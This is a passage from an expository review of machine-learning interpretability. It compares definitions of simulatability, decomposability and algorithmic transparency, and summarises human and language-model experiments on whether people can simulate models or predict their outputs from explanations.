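- Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, considered the usual form of training, in which each step uses only a sample of the data. They proved convergence to points of zero slope for networks without activation functions, the family to which uvx belongs.

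A point of zero slope may be a poor solution, as it is at u = v = 0. None of these results proves that the solution is unique. By Lipton's standard, deep networks still aren't algorithmically transparent, though theorists understand their training better than they did in 2016.

### How later surveys changed the scheme

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey changed Lipton's scheme in two ways. It nested the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. It also redefined algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model produces any given output from its input, so this level now concerns prediction rather than training.

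In the revised scheme, a small decision tree with understandable features is simulatable. A tree too large for a person to work through is only decomposable, and a still larger one that uses complicated combinations of features is only algorithmically transparent. Algorithmic transparency has become a minimum standard for models that people can analyse only with mathematical tools. Neural networks, support vector machines and combinations of many trees don't meet it.

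Barredo Arrieta and colleagues still partly follow Lipton's definition. They call linear models transparent because people can understand their error surface, and deep networks opaque because nobody can observe theirs in full. These facts concern training and don't bear directly on whether a user can follow a prediction.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) combines the two ideas in the same way. It defines algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand how a model generates its output, and gives the example of k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar stored ones. This method only stores its training data, so there is little training to understand. But the paper's explanation of why neural networks lack algorithmic transparency refers to their training objective, whose solution has to be approximated.

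*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigns each method a primary kind of transparency. It uses the new meaning of algorithmic transparency, defining it without reference to training as a mathematical process from input to output that is open to scrutiny. Only k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, receive this label. The paper classes decision trees as simulatable, partly because it limits standard trees to a depth of six, and so to at most 64 leaves. It classes linear regression, Lipton's own example of algorithmic transparency, as decomposable.

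Other papers vary in how they define the term. *Greybox XAI* (2022) and *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) adopt both the nesting and the new definition. *NEWRON* (2021) requires users to understand both how an algorithm generates the parameters and how the model produces its output. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) stays close to Lipton's definition, applying the term only to models whose training people can investigate mathematically.

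The word "algorithmic" probably leads to the confusion, because a trained model is also an algorithm. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, correctly link algorithmic transparency to the learning algorithm, but then describe it as understanding that algorithm's "decision-making processes", although the trained model makes the decisions. They also attributed to Lipton a scheme with explainability as the overall term. Lipton's overall term is interpretability, and they added a footnote correcting the error in a version posted in November 2026.

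### Does the nesting hold?

Under Lipton's definitions, simulatability and decomposability are properties of the finished model, while algorithmic transparency is a property of the procedure that produced it. Different procedures can produce the same model. A standard tree-building algorithm is greedy, meaning that it picks the question that looks best at each point and never revises that choice. GOSDT, one of the methods that Billa and colleagues tested, instead searches for a provably optimal tree, and can take up to 100 times as long. If both return the same small tree, a person can simulate it equally well, but only GOSDT guarantees that no better tree exists.

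The table applies Lipton's definitions to five models:

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 3 anonymous features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Short formula with familiar variables, found by random search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network with 3 hidden units | Yes | Only if the hidden units have a meaning | No |
| Linear model with 3,000 familiar features | No | Yes, if its weights have an intuitive meaning | Yes |
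| Support vector machine with complex features | No | No | Yes |

The first row is an example of simulatability without decomposability, since anyone can multiply three numbers by three weights without knowing what the numbers represent. In the second row, the formulas are decomposable, but the algorithm that produces them is not transparent. The benchmark's symbolic regression program evolves formulas by trial and error until its time runs out, so two runs may return different formulas, though each is easy to read.

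The last row contradicts Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' claim that support vector machines fail at every level. These models separate two classes with the widest possible margin, and their standard training problem has no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck. They are therefore algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense, even though their predictions can be very hard to follow. The survey *Explainable AI* (2021), by contrast, lists them among models that have all three properties.

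Lipton's own discussion also conflicts with nesting. Lipton writes that developers who choose between linear and deep models must often trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability. Deep networks can work on raw features that people understand, whereas a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to perform as well. If every decomposable model were algorithmically transparent, nobody could gain decomposability by giving up algorithmic transparency. *NEWRON* takes its definitions from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, but it describes its own decomposable models as algorithmically transparent only "in some cases".

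The nesting works better with the new definition. Someone who can carry out every step of a prediction surely understands how the model gets from input to output, so every simulatable model is algorithmically transparent in that sense. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also require a simulatable linear model to have readable features, which excludes the model with anonymous features. Their scheme is coherent as a scale of how easily a person can follow a prediction.

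But the new definition does not clearly exclude neural networks. Every step from a network's input to its output is ordinary arithmetic, and if its owner publishes the weights, anyone can inspect the whole process. Read literally, Billa and colleagues' definition would include such a network. If the definition also requires people to understand the process, then a huge tree with complicated features should fail too, yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues keep such trees at the lowest level. Like Belle and Papantonis, they exclude networks because they are difficult to train, but that reason comes from Lipton's definition. Applied consistently, it would also count against greedy trees, because their training isn't guaranteed to find the best tree.

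The change of meaning also leaves Lipton's original concept without a name. Suppose a hospital retrains a risk model every month on new patients. Staff may be able to follow each prediction of the current version from input to output, but they can't tell from this whether next month's training will converge to a sensible model, or whether a second run on the same data would produce a different one.

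## Can people simulate the models that are called transparent?

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can carry out all its calculations in reasonable time. Only experiments can show whether people can do this, but researchers who called their models interpretable seldom ran any. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would assert that a class of models, such as rule lists, was interpretable, and then present an algorithm that found better models in that class.

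They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the system, and researchers check whether they make fewer errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people, often laypeople, and a simplified task. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation (which may be the model itself) and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change to produce a different one.
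- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A formal measure, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights, stands in for them.

Each level requires fewer resources than the one before it but gives weaker evidence about the application. The formal measures also depend on the experiments, because having few weights is evidence of interpretability only if somebody has shown that people do better with fewer weights. The main experiments on simulating transparent models are human-grounded, and nearly all their participants were laypeople recruited online.

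### Three models worked out by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 paid participants through Prolific. Each person simulated a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The synthetic data had two, three or five unnamed numerical features, so nobody could draw on prior knowledge. The analysis covers the 930 people who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had really tried.

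Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the regression, they filled in a worksheet that told them to multiply each input by its weight, add up the results and a constant, apply the logistic function, and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for every unit. Slack and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer of three units, but the sample worksheet in their paper has two such layers. With two inputs, the second layer raises the number of multiplications from 9 to 18.

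Participants then answered a "what if" question about a slightly different input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. In the sample worksheet, one input changes from −85 to −89 and the other stays at −17. This raises the first hidden unit from 206.54 to 216.22. Its weights into the next layer are all zero or negative, so the units there stay at zero and the answer is still "no". Someone who understood the network could see this without redoing the calculation.

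Guessing would give the right answer half the time on either task. The 930 participants did as follows:

| Model | Correct on simulation | Correct on "what if" | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better with trees than with regression or the network on both tasks. On simulation, the difference between regression and the network was not significant. Slack and colleagues multiplied each p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered, and without that correction this one would be about 0.046, so the result is borderline. On the "what if" questions, people did significantly better with regression than with the network, where they scored no better than chance.

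This partly supports Lipton's argument that a model's family doesn't determine whether it is transparent. People could simulate a tiny network about as well as a logistic regression. But many who had just worked out the network's output could not tell how a small change in the input would affect it, so they had followed the steps without learning much about the model. Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable only if people can do both tasks, a standard that the trees and logistic regressions met but the networks did not.

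The standard is low, however, because people only have to do better than guessing. If everyone who couldn't do a task guessed, a score of 77% would mean that about 54% could do it, and a score of 64% would mean about 27%. This calculation is rough, since people who understand a task also make mistakes. Still, it suggests that most participants could not reliably run a logistic regression with at most five features, even with a worksheet listing what to multiply.

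### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure that could replace experiments with people. They proposed counting the operations a computer performs to run the model on a particular input. In a tree, each question takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has reached a leaf, and making the comparison. Two more operations are needed at the end. In their example tree, one input reaches its answer at depth 5, after 17 operations, and another at depth 10, after 32. The same tree is therefore easier to simulate for some inputs than for others. The count corresponds to Lipton's second subtype of simulatability, the work that one prediction requires, and does not measure the total size of the model.

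The operation count did predict how long people took, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but it showed no clear trend for regressions or networks. The counts for regressions and networks also didn't overlap, so it's hard to tell whether people struggled with networks because the calculations were long or for some other reason. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model above about 100 operations, but the only models of that size in the study were networks. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, then, the count is a reasonable proxy for time, but it is a reasonable proxy for accuracy only among trees.

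### Apartment prices with visible and hidden coefficients

People who use a model at work rarely need to calculate its output, because the system shows it to them, but they do need to use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied how well people do this in four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side.

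The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and square feet) or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients or only its predictions. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features. With one exception, the researchers used apartments for which both models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Every participant also saw all eight features of each apartment. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

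For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. For ten ordinary apartments, whose average price was about $1.2 million, the mean results were:

| Presentation of the model | Error in guessing its prediction | Distance of own estimate from its prediction | Error in own estimate |
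|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| 8 features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| 2 features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| 8 features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers expected, people were best at simulating the small model with visible coefficients. But they were worst at simulating the large model with visible coefficients, even though they had every number needed to calculate its predictions exactly. They evidently estimated instead, and eight coefficients were too many for them to use. Showing people a model's coefficients may therefore not help them simulate it.

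The researchers also expected people to follow the small visible model more closely than the large hidden one. Doing so would have improved people's estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were. The researchers found no significant difference. An analysis in the preprint's appendix does show a significant effect of visibility, but in the opposite direction. People's estimates were about $12,000 further from the model's predictions when they could see the coefficients. Having any model reduced people's errors by roughly $100,000, while the largest difference between the four presentations was about $16,000.

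### Visible coefficients and large mistakes

The last two apartments were unusual, and the model priced them far too high. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but $1.5 million is clearly too much for such a small place, even with three bathrooms. People who saw the model's coefficients estimated about $1.43 million on average, and people who didn't see them estimated about $1.31 million. Those who saw the coefficients therefore corrected the model less, which is the opposite of what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected.

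The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.1 million. People who saw the coefficients made larger errors than people who didn't, and people without a model made the smallest errors.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones. The main results were the same. The third experiment produced an exception. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

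weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People again followed the small visible model no more closely than the large hidden one, but this time seeing the coefficients did not make them worse at correcting the two unusual prices.

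Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exception. Coefficients may distract people from the apartment, and people who have already priced the apartment have had a chance to notice its odd layout. Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, may also have contributed. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. For the unusual apartments, an accurate guess of the prediction would have been far too high as a price.

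The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. About half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, the average estimates were:

| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
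| With the warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

The harm from visible coefficients therefore doesn't depend on people anchoring on their own guesses, and a short warning can remove it. This fits the idea that the coefficients caused "information overload" by taking up attention, but that is still a conjecture because the researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned. Developers can still act on the result, for example by flagging unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, or hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose all three but have directly tested only the warning.

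### New concepts in rule sets

Feature counts and operation counts treat every addition to a model as equally hard for the reader. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether some kinds of complexity are harder than others. They used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that the reader searches for the one that applies. They wrote the rules by hand to control each kind of complexity separately. The rules recommended either meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could answer from experience, and each question was about a different alien.

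In three separate tasks, participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether changing one observation would change whether it was correct. The researchers varied the size of the rule set, how often it repeated conditions, and how many new concepts it introduced. For instance, a rule set might define an alien as "unsettled" if it is coughing and sleepy, and use "unsettled" in several rules. This makes the rules shorter, but the reader has to learn a definition.

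New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in all three tasks and in both the food and medicine settings. Slack and colleagues' summary of these six experiments, with 150 people each, is that greater complexity made people slower but had no significant connection with their accuracy. Given enough time, people apparently compensate for a harder explanation by reading it more slowly. A nurse at a bedside may not have that time, so equal accuracy in an online experiment doesn't mean that two rule sets would work equally well on a ward.

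Many algorithms for learning rules penalise complexity, and developers have to decide which kind to penalise. Lage and colleagues' experiments suggest that reducing the number of new definitions should take priority over reducing repetition.

### Rules or weights?

Slack and colleagues' participants did better with trees than with weighted sums. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found that neither form is better in general. They used two datasets, one on wine quality and one on whether mushrooms are edible, and limited each to six attributes.

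Their participants, however, were simulating a neural network with the help of a surrogate, which was a tree or a set of weights fitted to imitate the network. The researchers chose cases in which the surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who applied it perfectly would score 90%. The results are therefore better evidence about how people read rules and weights than about whether they can simulate a model that consists of them.

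The study covered 340 people and 27,600 trials. Some participants saw rules, some saw weights, and some saw a mixture. The explanation was on the screen in some trials, and participants had to rely on memory in the others.

For mushrooms, people who could see the rules predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. For wine, people given the weights did better, but the difference was significant only when they worked from memory (72.3% with weights and 63.9% with rules). People who had learned rules did much worse when they could no longer see them, while those who had learned weights showed no significant drop.

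Bin Rawshan and colleagues also gave people the harder task of changing one attribute so that the network would give the other answer. For wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the difference between weights and rules was not significant. People had to choose both an attribute and a new value, so these scores can't be compared with the 50% that guessing achieves on a yes-or-no prediction.

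The results probably differed between the datasets partly because the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree. The mushroom tree was also two leaves smaller than the wine tree, which may have helped. But in a more direct test of size, people did about as well with six weights as with three, and with trees of depth three as with trees of depth two.

This seems to conflict with the apartment experiments, in which people were far better at simulating two visible coefficients than eight. But those participants had to predict a price, whereas predicting a category only requires knowing whether a total is above or below zero. In interviews with 24 students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that some added up only the largest contributions. Others used only the signs of the weights and judged from a picture of the attribute values. Such shortcuts often give the right category, even with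 six weights, but they would give a poor estimate of a price.

The team then built CoXAM, a computer model of how a person remembers an explanation and chooses between seven strategies of this kind. After they fitted it to each participant, its average accuracy on the prediction task had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' across twelve conditions. On the task of changing an attribute, the correlation was 0.72. CoXAM could become a proxy measure in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, and a more realistic one than a count of operations, because it accounts for people forgetting and saving effort. But matching the people it was fitted to doesn't show that it can predict how new people will handle a new explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend it for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test with real users.

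### Simulation and useful understanding

Slack and colleagues defend simulation as a minimum requirement. They imagine a defence lawyer whose client has received a high risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to check that the score follows from the client's data, and to argue about how it would change if one fact were different. Both tasks require simulating the model, so a model that people can't simulate doesn't meet the lawyer's needs.

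In the apartment experiments, the group that simulated the model best did not follow it more closely when it was right than the other groups did. People who could see only the predictions corrected the model's worst mistakes better than people who could also see how it worked. Being able to simulate the model was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for catching a bad prediction.

People simulate a model by applying its formula to the features it uses, but to catch its mistakes they have to notice something the formula ignores. In this case, it was that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Practice with the formula may draw attention away from such details. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had used the small visible model made initial estimates for new apartments before seeing its predictions, and their estimates were close to those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh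 and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the price per bathroom and per square foot from the model. This helps as long as the formula works, but people may also repeat the model's mistakes when they think they are judging for themselves.

The coefficients did, however, help the researchers find the model's weakness. They could see that $350,000 per bathroom was a large amount, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. They were studying the whole model and looking for flaws, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Transparency may be more useful to people who audit a model before its release than to people who use its predictions every day, though none of these experiments compared the two groups.

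The experiments also tested only small models, and most participants had no training in the task. The 2026 study excluded a further 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, so its results describe only those who passed, roughly half of the people who tried.

Unnamed features and alien patients prevent people from using prior knowledge, which makes the comparison fair but also rules out any test of whether meaningful features help an expert. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect expertise to matter. A clinician may already think of autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, and so might need almost no time to process a rule that uses this category, while a layperson would need longer. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know.

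An hour-long online experiment also can't show what happens when someone uses the same model for months and learns where it fails. That would take an application-grounded experiment, such as one in which professional valuers price real apartments over several months, with only some of them shown the model's coefficients.

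## How is simulatability used to judge explanations?

Nobody can work out a deep network's output by hand in reasonable time, so by Lipton's definition no deep network is simulatable, however good the explanations that come with it. Researchers who evaluate explanations therefore use the term in a second sense. They test whether people predict a model's output more accurately after seeing an explanation. People can make these predictions however they like, including from general knowledge, without following the model's calculations.

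The usual measure is a difference in accuracy:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people correctly predict 70% of a model's outputs without explanations and 76% with them, the gain is 6 percentage points. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For example, if a classifier labels a hostile film review "positive", the correct prediction is "positive".

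Without the subtraction, explanations would get credit for what people already know. Anyone who can read a film review will usually agree with a classifier that is right 90% of the time, whatever explanation comes with it.

### Forward and counterfactual tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments that isolated the effect of explanations in this way. Their forward simulation test had four steps:

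1. The participant studied 16 inputs with their correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The participant predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The participant returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the altered version. The second round added only an explanation of the original output. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that people devise the alterations themselves, but Hase and Bansal supplied them because this is easier at scale.

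Several controls in Hase and Bansal's forward test stopped people from scoring well for the wrong reasons. The test used different inputs for the explanations and the predictions. In some earlier studies, participants had to predict the same output that was being explained, which is trivial with LIME because its linear model indicates the output. Hase and Bansal also chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so someone who always gave the true label would score only 50%. Finally, people had to answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that applied to very few inputs could have looked better than it was.

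The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual responses. Some predicted whether a neural network would label a film review positive or negative, and others whether a network would classify a person in census data as earning more than $50,000. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five features with their weights.
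- Anchor gave a rule under which the model nearly always produces the same output, such as "the review contains 'bittersweet'".
- The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- The prototype method used a network that classifies an input by its closest match among a set of typical cases, and showed people that case.
- The composite combined the other four.

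The table shows the gains in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two group the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

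Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant. LIME helped people with the census data, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. The margins of error are about 8 to 13 points either way, so the other explanations may also have helped. Even the two significant results are uncertain, because with 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one would on average look significant even if no explanation worked. The prototype method also uses its own network, so the people who used it were predicting the outputs of a different model from the one LIME explained.

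In one example, the network had labelled a review of "a bittersweet film" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words flipped the output to negative, but only 7 of 13 responses predicted this. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no prediction for the new version. LIME gave tiny weights to all three changed words, which suggested that the output would stay the same. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish the factors that are sufficient for an output from those that are necessary.

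Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People gave the composite some of the highest ratings, yet it produced no clear gain in accuracy. Hase and Bansal stress that they haven't shown there is no link between ratings and accuracy. Still, a developer who asks users whether they like an explanation may learn little about whether it helps them.

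### Explanations that give away the answer

Explanations in ordinary language often contain the output they explain. Suppose a model is asked what marathon runners risk by pushing themselves too hard, and it picks "exhaustion". If it explains that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, a reader can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without learning anything about the model.

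In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction that sorts explanations into those that give away the output and those that don't, calculates the gain in accuracy for each group, and averages the two gains with equal weight. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the output and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 have no effect. The ordinary gain is 27 points, but the adjusted gain is 15. The correction matters because leakage is common. They estimate that even explanations written by people leaked the output about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

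They also replaced the human participant with a language model they had trained to predict the outputs, after checking this substitution in two experiments with people. Many later studies make the same substitution. It makes large tests practical, but the results show what helps a language model, which may not help a person.

### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model can explain its own answer, either by reasoning step by step before answering (called a chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such explanations let people predict the model's answers to related questions. GPT-4, for example, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslims and pork is uncommon there. This is a reasonable account of Morocco, but it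 would mislead a reader into expecting the same answer about pork belly, which GPT-4 said is not hard to find.

Predictions based on the explanations were right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the explanations people found most plausible did not lead to the best predictions. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations improved the predictions.

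Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) supplied that baseline. Each participant saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth created the follow-ups in seven ways. Three used language models, and the others used controlled edits, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"

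The 28 participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A gain of 2 percentage points in a sample this small is weak evidence for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people. The increase in confidence is much larger, though some of it may come from seeing the same question a second time. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that turned out to be irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer.

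Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, which they call judges. The weaker judge gained about 30 points from explanations and the stronger one about 15, far more than people did. The judges were poor substitutes for people here, because their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, and random yes-or-no guesses would match 50% of the time. The gain also depended on the follow-up questions, and for people it ranged from −2 points on one set written by a language model to +6 on questions with added background facts.

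Hong and Roth's next study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), appeared in June and compared self-written explanations with feature attributions. Three small open models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. To obtain attributions, Hong and Roth altered parts of the passage, recorded how the answer changed, and put the most influential part into a sentence template. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions as a range across the three models.

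| Explanation shown to the judge | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and its top words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The judge learned almost nothing from single words, and more fluent wording did not help. Step-by-step reasoning helped far more than justifications written afterwards, although the January study had found no such advantage on a different task.

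The largest gains, however, come mostly from information that isn't specific to the model. When the judge read Llama's reasoning and predicted the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama's own answers. In one case, the question asked about an Office of Eastern Medicine, but the passage mentioned only a Western one. The judge expected the model to give a founding date until it read reasoning that pointed out the mismatch. This is a fact about the passage, so it would help predict any careful reader's answer.

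Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found the same pattern in 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models judged 7,000 pairs of cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, which differed from the first in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

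normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the normalised gain is 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, which corresponds to accuracy increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

They then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that another model can't supply, but in every family, another model's explanations provided at least 88% of the benefit.

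### Replacing people with language models

The studies above used language models mainly to test explanations written by other language models. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rank methods that explain a text classifier through "concepts", which are patterns in its internal activity described by the words that trigger them. A language model playing the user, called the simulator, first reads a description of the task and sometimes a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then reads examples with the classifier's outputs, and finally predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts that come without explanations.

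The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and other settings, and cost about $7. No study with human participants could approach that scale. Non-negative matrix factorization produced the most useful concepts overall, and it ranked first with each of three different simulators. Two other techniques ranked below giving no explanation. However, the researchers acknowledge that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

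When the prompt contained the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because the simulator classified the texts itself and ignored the concepts. A second version therefore hid the labels, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", and explanations then produced a clear gain.

In September 2026, some of the same researchers showed that both versions are unreliable. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other simulators and added feature attributions and written justifications. Given only the task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. These simulators did so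 without seeing any of the classifier's outputs, presumably because the same ambiguous texts mislead both the simulators and the classifier.

Explanations added little to such scores, even when they differed greatly in quality. In a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and marked these as evidence against the class. Both led to an average score of 0.712. Telling the simulator to imitate another classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could not simply solve the task itself.

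To test the version with hidden labels, the researchers invented an explanation that only names the class. It identifies "surgeon" as the concept behind Class_0 but doesn't describe how the classifier recognises surgeons. This baseline beat every concept method they tested. Once the simulator knows which label means "surgeon", it can again classify the texts itself. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a synonym or a list of typical words reveals the same thing.

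Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for future tests:

- Include many cases in which the model is wrong, since these reveal how it differs from a good solver of the task.
- Add a baseline that leaks the labels, and distrust a ranking that puts it first.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
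- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. But stronger simulators can also solve more tasks without explanations, which makes the last recommendation harder to follow.

### Prediction, faithfulness and understanding

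People can predict a model's outputs correctly without knowing how it works. A mortgage broker may learn from experience that a bank's model rejects most self-employed applicants, and so predict its decisions well without having seen the formula. The apartment experiments showed that seeing the formula doesn't guarantee good predictions either.

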